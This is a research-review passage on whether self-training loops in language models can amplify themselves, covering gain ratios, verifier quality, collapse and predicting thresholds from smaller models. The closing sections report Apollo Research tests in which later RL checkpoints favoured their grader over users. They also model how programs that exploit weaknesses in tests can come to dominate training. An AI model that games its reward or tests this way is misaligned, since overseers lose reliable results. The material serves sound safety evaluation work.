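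Chu and colleagues checked the assumed preferences with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. In the first round, the judge preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9 percent of the time, but preferred the answer built from parts only 21.1 percent of the time. The second figure first passed 50 percent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 percent. Splitting a task helps only when the solver can handle the parts, so this source of training data has its own competence threshold. The loop crossed that threshold because the solver-challenger pairs were reliable from the start.

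The judge also started out competent, since it was an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to recognize good answers. The experiment shows that a competent judge can keep improving along with the solver, but it does not test whether the loop could begin with a poor judge.

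## Whether the gains feed on themselves

A loop is self-amplifying only if its gains don't shrink from one round to the next. Making progress for ten rounds, as in J-Zero, isn't enough.

Alan Turing asked a similar question in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he compared minds to atomic piles, the first nuclear reactors. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, because each neutron releases, on average, fewer than one other. Above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply. In a few "super-critical" minds, one idea leads to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too.

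### The gain ratio

The gain ratio, g, corresponds to the number of new neutrons per neutron. It is the improvement in one round divided by the improvement in the round before. If the first round gains d and g stays constant, later rounds gain dg, dg², dg³ and so on. When g is below 1, the total is finite however long the loop runs:

d + dg + dg² + … = d/(1 − g)

If the first round gains 5 points and each later gain is g times the one before, the total gain is 10 points when g is 0.5, 25 when g is 0.8 and 50 when g is 0.9. When g is just below 1, a small increase in g makes the total much larger. At g = 1 the loop gains 5 points every round without end, and above 1 each gain is larger than the last.

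It is hard to distinguish these cases in short experiments. After three rounds, the loop with g = 0.9 has gained 13.6 points and the loop with g = 1 has gained 15. Many self-training studies stop after two or three rounds, which gives only one or two ratios, each calculated from two noisy differences. Shrinking gains also don't prove that there is a limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get smaller every time, but g rises toward 1 and their sum grows without bound.

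The choice of scale matters as well. A score that can't exceed 100 percent has to flatten eventually, so g measured in percentage points must fall below 1 even if the model's skill keeps growing. Log-odds have no upper limit. Two invented examples show how much this changes the ratio:

| Accuracy over three rounds | g in points | g in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 → 75 → 87.5 → 93.75% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.77, 0.90 |
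| 1 → 2 → 4 → 8% | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.01, 1.03 |

The first model halves its errors in every round. Its gains seem to be shrinking toward zero in points, but in log-odds they settle at 0.69 per round. The second model seems to be accelerating sharply in points, but its log-odds rise at an almost constant rate.

Another measure is the hardest problem the model can solve. On this measure, the addition loop of Lee and colleagues had a gain ratio of 1 for more than 80 rounds, as it went from 16 digits to 100 one digit at a time. It is the clearest case so far of a loop whose gains did not shrink, but the researchers fixed the step size in advance, and each new problem was only slightly harder than the last.

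### Three rounds of Knights and Knaves

In the logic-puzzle experiments of Qi and colleagues, the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters started at 31.0 percent and reached 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent in three rounds of training on its own verdicts. The gains were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points, so g was 0.27 and then 0.31. In log-odds the ratios are 0.25 and 0.30, so the 100 percent ceiling does not explain the slowdown. If g stayed at 0.3, all further rounds together would add about a third of a point.

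Even these numbers overstate the loop's gains, because each is the best result from four settings for how unanimous the verdicts had to be. A developer without true labels could not have identified the best setting. In the third round, three of the four settings left the model below the 43.3 percent at which it started the round. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10.3 percent to 17.5 percent after the first round and 20.3 percent after the second, then fell to 19.7 percent after the third.

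The model could still learn from its own answers in the second round. When Qi and colleagues replaced its verdicts with true ones in that round, accuracy rose from 40.7 to 53.2 percent, a larger gain than in the first round, so the weak point was evidently the model's judgement. Using harder puzzles in the second round, about four or five people, also helped a little: the best setting reached 44.8 percent, which raises g from 0.27 to 0.42. But even when an oracle supplied the verdicts in both rounds of this easy-to-hard sequence, the gain shrank from 15.6 points in the first round to 6.7 in the second.

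Results vary more in other loops that ran for several rounds. The self-rewarding Llama model gained 5.5 points against GPT-4 Turbo in its first round and 5.0 in its second, so g was 0.91 in points but only 0.68 in log-odds. MM-Zero gained an average of 1.1 points a round over its first three rounds and 1.25 over the next two. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points in the second round and 0.7 in the third, a ratio of 2.3, but lost 2.6 points in the fourth. When gains are small, a single ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence that they feed on themselves.

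### The gap closes at every size

Song and colleagues tested whether larger models can keep such a loop going for longer, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers to GSM8K questions as correct or incorrect after some written reasoning, and the researchers then trained it on the answers it accepted. Before each new round, they measured the generation-verification gap again. This is a more direct test than tracking accuracy because the gap is roughly what the next round can gain.

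The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in all four models. Updating the models by reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning did not prevent this, and the same pattern appeared on the harder MATH problems. If size alone made the loop self-amplifying somewhere between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the gap should have lasted longer in the largest model. These are older models from one family, so the result does not rule out a change at a larger scale or with a better way of judging.

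For a single problem, the gap equals p(1 − p)J/m, where m is the share of answers the model accepts. The gap vanishes if J falls to zero, meaning the model can no longer tell its remaining errors from its correct answers. It also vanishes if p reaches 0 or 1, because the model is then always wrong or always right on that problem and selecting among its answers can't help. Song and colleagues found signs of the second process. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the answers were becoming less varied. They suggest that the model fails to recognize rare correct answers and settles on wrong ones.

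The judging method also affected how long the loop lasted. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gap was nearly gone after one round. This method tends to make accuracy on each question very high or very low immediately, whereas written judgements raise it slightly on most questions. A method that starts with a large gap can therefore use it up sooner.

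### A growing gain that did not repeat

An exact external check removes the problem of failing judgement. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested whether gains then lead to further gains. The model gets examples of a text change, such as "Ada Lovelace" becoming "A. Lovelace", and has to write a short program that makes the same change to other text. Strozzi generated the tasks by running random programs on names, dates and email addresses. This takes little compute, and software can check any proposed program exactly, but working out a program from the examples is hard.

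The base model was a version of Qwen3-4B already trained on such programs with up to three parts. In each round, the model received two examples per task and wrote several programs. Strozzi kept those that also worked on the hidden examples and used them to train the next version. Strozzi used no larger model at any stage. The score was the share of 200 test tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. "Hard" tasks included programs with four parts, one more than in training.

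| Tasks | Training runs | First gain (points) | Second gain (points) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | 6.4 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| Easy | Average of four | 7.2 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| Hard | One | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.22 |
| Hard | Average of four | 5.1 | 2.8 | 0.55 |

Strozzi's experiment leaves no good evidence that the second gain on hard tasks is larger than the first, though with four runs and two rounds it can't exclude gains of about equal size. The single run had looked like the start of a self-amplifying loop, but when Strozzi repeated the whole procedure with different random seeds, the average second gain was little more than half the first. Across the four runs, the average score on these tasks rose from 38 to about 46 percent. In that range, the ratio of the two gains is nearly the same in points as in log-odds, so the score ceiling doesn't explain the smaller second gain. The single run's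 result also depended on which two examples were visible. Its figures average over six choices of examples, and on the one choice used to score the four runs, it gained exactly 4.0 points in each round.

Strozzi uses "amplification" for gains that do not accelerate and that stay within what the base model could reach with many more attempts. The term can mislead, because a self-amplifying loop would count as "compounding" in the paper. That word covers accelerating gains and also any result beyond the base model's reach, which are separate properties. A loop could solve problems beyond the base model's reach while its gains slow, or its gains could accelerate for a while within the base model's range.

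To measure that range, Strozzi compared the models with 8 and 64 attempts per task:

| Tasks | Model | Solved in 8 attempts | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Base | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easy | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | Base | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the base model with eight attempts, but worse with 64 in all four training runs on both sets of tasks. Training had made some solutions more common and others so rare that even 64 attempts often missed them. Strozzi notes that the check may contribute to this, since it reinforces only programs that the model already writes and does nothing to encourage further exploration.

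### Can training produce new abilities?

The same reversal is central to a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the total gain can't exceed what the base model already solves in a very large number of attempts, and g must eventually fall below 1. For the loop to amplify itself, training must make some previously unsolvable problems solvable, so that their solutions can serve as new training data.

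*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compares trained models with their base models on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was in the hundreds. Only 0 to 1 percent of problems on two mathematics benchmarks were solved by the trained model alone, with up to 1,024 attempts, aெresult cited in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026). *ProRL* (2025) reports the opposite. Its training ran for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model that was occasionally reset. Pass@k rose at every k, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had never solved, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than any it had trained on.

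Part of the disagreement is about what "never solved" means. A problem with a success rate of 0.1 percent has a 77 percent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 50 percent, solving it will probably count as a new ability, although the base model could already do so occasionally. Strozzi saw this happen with task types that had only a handful of examples in the test set. For several of these types, the base model solved none of the test examples, but it solved 5 to 38 percent of the tasks in a larger sample.

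The total can mislead in the other direction as well, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Raising the success rate p on a problem changes its pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 1/8 per attempt is almost certain to solve it at least once in k = 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. Total pass@256 could therefore fall even if the model has learned to solve some new problems.

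Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems to check this. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A wrong answer in this set-up earned −1 rather than 0, so the model could still learn to avoid its failed attempts and try something else.

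Counts of problems gained and lost need a correction for chance. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3 percent of the problems that the base model had solved and newly solved 5.4 percent. But two batches of attempts from one unchanged model would also differ, because the model would solve some of its rarely solved problems only in the first batch and others only in the second.

Yang makes this correction when comparing 20 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from. Each model made eight attempts per problem. Yang took the trained model's score on problems the base model always got wrong and subtracted the base model's score on problems the trained model always got wrong. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also sampled more answers or read the solutions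 for 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. Only about five of these cases (3.5 percent) held up.

The comparison included ProRL v2, a successor to the model in dispute. Its whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers within the 8,000-token limit used in its training. Across the models, much of the apparent improvement at tight limits also came from finishing within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better with a limit of 4,000 tokens, they scored 68 percent and their base models 44 percent, but the base models reached 80 percent with a limit of 64,000.

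This is strong evidence that published models gained little new ability in physics and mathematics. It is less relevant to the best cases for *ProRL*, such as graph colouring, which Yang did not test. Sharpening alone also does not easily explain the Manufactoria puzzles, which a model learned to solve only after training with partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a model needs some external structure before rewards can teach it to solve problems it always fails. New abilities seem possible, but in the clearest cases the researchers, rather than the loop itself, supplied a graded reward or an ordered set of tasks.

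The loss of variety may be easier to reverse than the pass@k curves suggest. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, the game of reaching a target number, and separated the opening of a solution from the calculation that follows. Training changed the probabilities of openings 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps. The model could still finish a solution when given an opening it had stopped using. Changes aimed at the openings restored up to 38 percent of the range of solutions without lowering pass@1.

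### A steep rise followed by a collapse

Fast early progress does not show that a loop will sustain itself. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems, using an external grader that ran each program and gave an all-or-nothing reward. The success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but the pattern recurred in shorter runs with several random seeds, in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

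Neither the external check nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse. Lin restarted training from saved versions of the model. After 20 more steps, the version from step 50 solved 81 percent of the problems and the version from step 150 solved none. However, scores from single steps were noisy. The step-150 version solved 41 percent at the start of its new run, even though it was thought to have already collapsed.

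Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimization, in which the model narrows to a few brittle patterns that once earned rewards. The training method may be much of the cause. Most runs used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that lacks GRPO's comparison within a group. In a chain of ten short runs, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 11.8 percent with REINFORCE and 20.7 percent with GRPO, but under both methods it lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved through a far longer training run, so training against an external check does not always lead to collapse. The collapse in Lin's experiment still shows that a model can be close to its highest competence just before the loop destroys it, so reaching a particular success rate does not make the loop safe.

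### The proposed introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) takes a more theoretical approach and ties the threshold to a model's knowledge of itself. It starts from John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann believed that machines below a "critical size" can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. The key was to give the machine a description of itself that it could both copy and follow.

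Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving AI needs an equivalent, which they call introspection. An introspective system can simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and use that evaluation to decide how to change itself. Their construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the theory of computation. For any computable way f of transforming programs, the theorem guarantees a program e that behaves exactly like its own transformed version, f(e). If f turns a program into one that simulates the original for T steps, evaluates it and writes an improved version, then e does this to itself.

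The theorem proves that such a program exists, but not that any language model works this way or that the changes will be improvements. Zhang and colleagues say that current models have only partial introspection, and they give no number for deciding whether a model is above or below the threshold. They also present introspection as necessary for sustained self-modification, but don't claim it is enough to improve performance.

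The conjecture has little support as an explanation of why self-training levels off. AlphaGo Zero improved from random play to a superhuman level without any model of its own workings. Zhang and colleagues would class that as a weaker form of self-improvement, because the designers supplied the learning procedure and the program could not change it. Their conjecture concerns systems that rewrite the way they improve. The Knights and Knaves loop sped up again as soon as it received correct verdicts, so it had slowed down for lack of them.

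### Does a loop need a criterion from outside?

Another argument holds that a closed loop has no direction in which to improve. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make it in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Suppose a model with output distribution Q produces the training data for a successor with distribution R. The successor's average loss is

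H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The first term is the entropy of Q, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far R is from Q and is smallest when they are identical. Perfect training on unselected outputs therefore reproduces the old model.

Zenil and colleagues also calculate how much outside data would correct a model that starts out wrong. If a share α of the data in each round is accurate outside data and the rest is the model's own output, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. When the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the error shrinks toward zero even though the share does too. When the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The current version of the paper therefore rejects as too strong the claim that the share of outside data must stay above a fixed minimum.

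Zenil and colleagues accept the rules of a game, a proof checker or the result of running a program as the outside criterion, so it doesn't have to be data or come from people. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out improvement in AlphaGo Zero, STaR and Absolute Zero. It applies most directly to training with no selection.

Self-judgement is an intermediate case. A model that filters its own answers is not just imitating itself, so the identity R = Q does not apply. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 9.7 points in one round from its own verdicts. But those verdicts draw on information the model already has, and once training has moved that information into its answers, judging them again adds little. This fits the vanishing gaps that Song and colleagues measured. The argument is therefore a more convincing reason to expect g to fall below 1 than to expect no gain in the first round.

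An external criterion avoids this limit but doesn't guarantee lasting growth, as the shrinking gains in Strozzi's experiment show. The loop also needs a steady supply of problems that are new, valid and just beyond the model's current ability. The addition loop had that supply because a sum can always be made longer. In most subjects, finding the next suitable problem is difficult.

### Self-training and automated AI research

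A September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* by Wu, Xu and colleagues, covers self-training as well as systems that edit their own software or run experiments. It finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey, notes that a process can produce stronger agents without getting better at producing them.

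AI laboratories often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean models helping to develop their successors, which is broader than a model training on its own answers. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's model research and development under human supervision. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Google DeepMind's leader attributed the laboratory's latest advances to progress of this kind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an outside estimate by the evaluation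 group METR, which judged, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had advanced in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance with coding caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Because models used in this way help to change the code, the data and the training methods, progress could accelerate even if g is below 1 in every loop that trains a model on its own answers. Such an acceleration would therefore not show that any of those loops had become self-amplifying.

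## Whether the boundary is sharp and can be predicted from smaller models

Developers usually try a training method on small models first, because large ones cost much more to train. When self-training fails in a small model, they need to know whether it will also fail in a larger one, or whether the larger one will be competent enough for it to work. Whether they can predict this from small models depends on how sharp the competence threshold is.

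### Three meanings of "sharp"

Suppose a developer has five models, each three times as large as the last, and each a little better at judging its own answers. Youden's index, J, rises evenly with size from −0.10 to 0.10. To isolate the effect of judgement, let every model start at 20 percent accuracy and copy its accepted answers perfectly, with TPR = (1 + J)/2 and FPR = (1 − J)/2 in every round. The odds rule for filtering then gives these accuracies, in percent:

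| Model | J | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | −0.10 | 17.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| B | −0.05 | 18.4 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.00 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| D | 0.05 | 21.6 | 40.5 | 93.2 |
| E (largest) | 0.10 | 23.4 | 65.0 | 99.9 |

A boundary can be called "sharp" because a smooth quantity changes sign there. J changes at a steady rate throughout, but it crosses zero at model C, where the direction of training reverses.

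A sharp boundary can also mean that the outcome rises steeply over a narrow range. After one round, accuracy increases by less than two points from each model to the next, but after 40 rounds B has failed and D has nearly succeeded. In this example, accuracy after T rounds climbs from 10 to 90 percent over a range of J about 2.2/T wide, which is 0.22 after 10 rounds and 0.055 after 40. The steepness therefore depends on the number of training rounds as well as on the models.

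Finally, a sharp boundary can mean that the outcome jumps, with no intermediate results however closely the models are spaced. The example jumps this way only with unlimited rounds. Ding's simulated transition, which occurs as the number of training problems changes, comes closer because each run either keeps its mix of answers or ends up giving one answer to everything.

Abrupt changes also occur during a single training run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes agents trained in a simple grid world. Their regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, drops in steps while a measure of their policy's complexity rises in matching steps. Such jumps during training do not imply a jump at some model size.

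### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden changes with model size before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and held that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic, which stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose quickly at 13 billion parameters.

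Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the sudden jumps in ability to how answers were scored. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability a, it gets the whole answer right with probability a¹⁰. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the all-or-nothing score rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 34.9 percent. More than nine-tenths of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many tokens GPT-3 got wrong in arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size.

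Under this explanation, the jump still matters for self-training, because in a loop that rewards only complete answers, the model learns from the all-or-nothing score. A model with a = 0.7 needs about 35 samples per correct ten-token answer, while one with a = 0.9 needs about three. Partial credit shows that the underlying skill grew gradually, which helps with prediction, but the loop still becomes workable over a narrow range of model sizes.

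In 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues found a different source of jumps by training many copies of the same small networks from different random starting points. Some copies learned the task and others did not, with few in between, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with scale. An experiment with one run per size could therefore show either a steady trend or a sudden jump, depending on luck. On this account, such a jump is a real difference in ability. So some emergent abilities are products of the scoring and others are not, and a chart of final scores against size is not enough to tell them apart.

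### Apparent jumps in self-training

The most striking jump in the self-training literature is on sudoku, where filtering helped a 72-billion-parameter model greatly and a 7-billion-parameter one not at all. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in other model families, where only the largest models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, gained substantially. But these models are about ten times the size of the next ones down. In the five-model example, a developer who went from B to D, a model nine times larger, without testing C would see accuracy rise from 0.5 to 93 percent and could not tell whether the rise was steep but continuous or a sudden jump.

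Qi and colleagues, who suggested a minimum accuracy of about 30 percent, used all-or-nothing scoring for Knights and Knaves puzzles, counting an answer only if it identified every person correctly. A model that guessed each person's type at random would solve a quarter of the two-person puzzles, an eighth of the three-person ones and so on, which averages 7.1 percent over puzzles with two to eight people. The smallest model scored 7.8 percent. On puzzles with two or three people it scored 21 percent, against 19 percent for guessing. It did hardly better than guessing, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky. Its failure fits the older condition that a model must do better than chance, and gives little support to a special threshold near 30 percent.

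Learning the answer format can also look like a jump in ability. It accounted for part of the first-round gain that Song and colleagues measured in two Qwen-1.5 models. A model that already followed the format would show a smaller gain from the same loop, even if its reasoning improved just as much.

Differences between runs matter most near the boundary. When J is close to zero, the average change in each round is small, and random variation in the samples can decide whether a model improves or gets worse. A single run can therefore easily mislead, as Strozzi's did when it showed growing gains that did not appear in the average over four runs. Locating a boundary takes several closely spaced model sizes and several runs at each, and few studies of self-training have both.

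### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose a short test of whether a model is worth training. The developer trains it with a majority-vote reward and records the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key. A wrong answer that differs from the majority answer counts as agreement, so reward accuracy falls below 1 percent only when nearly every sample is wrong and still gets rewarded. A model whose common answers are mostly right should take longer to collapse.

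The collapse step was tested as a predictor on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Each model was also trained on about 17,000 problems with rewards based on the true answers, and its gain was measured on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later generally gained more. The collapse step predicted the gains better than a common alternative, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

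With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues report that all seven tests together used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when they changed the training settings.

Seven models are a small sample, and these fall into two clusters, one below 25 steps and one above 110. The correlation may come mostly from the difference between the clusters. If the three models that collapsed early were also the three that gained least, an unrelated indicator would have had a 1 in 35 chance of picking out the same three. That is reasonable evidence that the test separates poor candidates from good ones, but not that it can rank the good ones.

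The formula He and colleagues use for reward accuracy compares the vote with the answer key, so the developer needs labelled problems to find the step, though not to train the model. They are therefore not quite right to list the test as needing no true answers.

The test is also less useful for predicting when larger models will collapse than for choosing among existing models. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. Developers therefore can't assume that larger models will collapse later. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward.

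### The Millennium Bridge

Engineers have met a boundary that showed in an underlying quantity but not in the outcome. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed strongly from side to side under the crowds. Its engineers, Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), explained the cause in *The London Millennium Footbridge*. When the deck moves sideways, people adjust their steps and push on it with a force roughly proportional to its speed. Each walker cancels a small part of the bridge's damping, the friction-like effect that makes a sway die away.

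In a test on the northern span, the sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking and then grew rapidly. If each walker removes the same amount of damping, half of it was already gone at 80 people. The sway gave almost no warning of this, but someone who measured the damping with 40 and then 80 walkers could have predicted the critical number by extending a straight line.

Verifier quality in a self-training loop plays a role similar to damping, since it can approach its critical value steadily while the loop keeps failing. One weakness of the comparison is that the engineers had measured how walkers affect damping, whereas no law guarantees that J rises linearly with model size.

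### What a failed test in a small model shows

For a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a planned model could improve itself in a self-training loop, failed loops in smaller models are poor evidence that it couldn't. In the five-model example, A and B end at 0.0 and 0.5 percent, which gives no reason to expect the 93 percent that D reaches. Their J values are a more useful guide, because J rises by 0.05 from A to B, and two more increases of the same size give D's value of +0.05.

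An evaluator can measure J without training anything, by having the model judge a sample of its own answers whose correctness is known. The sample has to be large, because with 50 right and 50 wrong answers the margin of error is about 0.2, far too wide to tell B from D. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes roughly 770 of each, and reducing it to 0.025 takes roughly 3,000 of each. Even that takes little compute compared with 40 rounds of training.

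The generation-verification gap can also be measured before training, but it can stay small just because the model rarely succeeds. A verifier that accepts 60 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones produces a gap of about 1 point when the success rate is 2 percent, and about 9 points when it is 30 percent. J should therefore give an earlier warning on tasks that small models seldom solve. The success rate needs its own trend line, because even a good verifier can't help if the model produces no correct answers to select.

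A low J can reflect a bad judging prompt rather than a lack of ability, so an evaluator should try several prompts before concluding that a model can't judge. A high average J can hide a type of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. Mistaking a bad prompt for a lack of ability is the more worrying error in a safety test, because it makes a model look further from the boundary than it is.

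### How far a trend can be trusted

The strongest evidence for extrapolating from smaller models is Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap, measured with written marks, rises with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The slope differs between model families, so a forecast for one family needs data from that family. They also found that the best cut-off for a filter was usually the same for small and large models on a given task, so a developer can save compute by tuning the filter on a small model.

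Other results have carried over to models a few times larger. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on tasks where their few-shot accuracy was no better than chance. They could sometimes use the results to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would do better than chance without fine-tuning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training fixes for problems such as deception and flattery, and the best fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

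Prediction within a single training run seems easier. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found across 13 models that the main part of the change in the weights grows linearly during reinforcement learning. By extending that line from early in training, they sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance. However, such a forecast would miss a collapse that starts later in the run.

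Trends across smaller models can also fail to continue at larger sizes. When Qwen-1.5 models judged their answers by multiple choice, the gap rose with each of the four smallest sizes. A developer extrapolating from those four would have expected a larger gap at 14 billion parameters, but it was negative. Ding's forecasts, which started from measurements of the untrained network, similarly missed many collapses.

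A result from one model may not hold in another, even when the method is the same. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test for reward-seeking, in which a model cares more about whatever produces its reward than about the intended task. They took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so it is unclear whether size, training data or something else explains the different results.

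Apollo Research has moved away from relying on tests of current models. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes such evaluations as useful for generating hypotheses, but adds that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo's researchers now give priority to how trends in training shape behaviour. This is a reason to measure underlying quantities, though the trends may not hold.

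These results favour limiting extrapolation to models a few times larger, in the same family and measured the same way. They do not justify a confident forecast across a tenfold gap in size like the one in the sudoku experiment.

### What a working loop strengthens

A larger model that crosses the boundary will get better at earning the reward, possibly through behaviour that nobody wanted. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

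Suppose 1 percent of a model's programs exploit a weakness in the tests, and that these programs pass 60 percent of the time while honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time. If the model trains only on programs that pass, and these rates stay fixed, the odds rule for filtering implies that each round multiplies the odds of exploiting programs by 1.5. Their share reaches 37 percent after ten rounds and 97 percent after twenty. If the model's honest attempts came to pass more often, the advantage would shrink, and exploiting programs would spread more slowly or even become less common.

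Suppose that a smaller model attempts the trick just as often but passes only 30 percent of the time when it does. The odds then fall by a quarter in each round, and after ten rounds the trick appears in fewer than one program in a thousand. Anyone testing the smaller model would conclude that training had removed the trick, but the same training would make it dominant in the larger model. Unwanted strategies can therefore have their own competence thresholds, and a trick's success rate when a small model tries it is a better warning sign than how often the model uses it after training.
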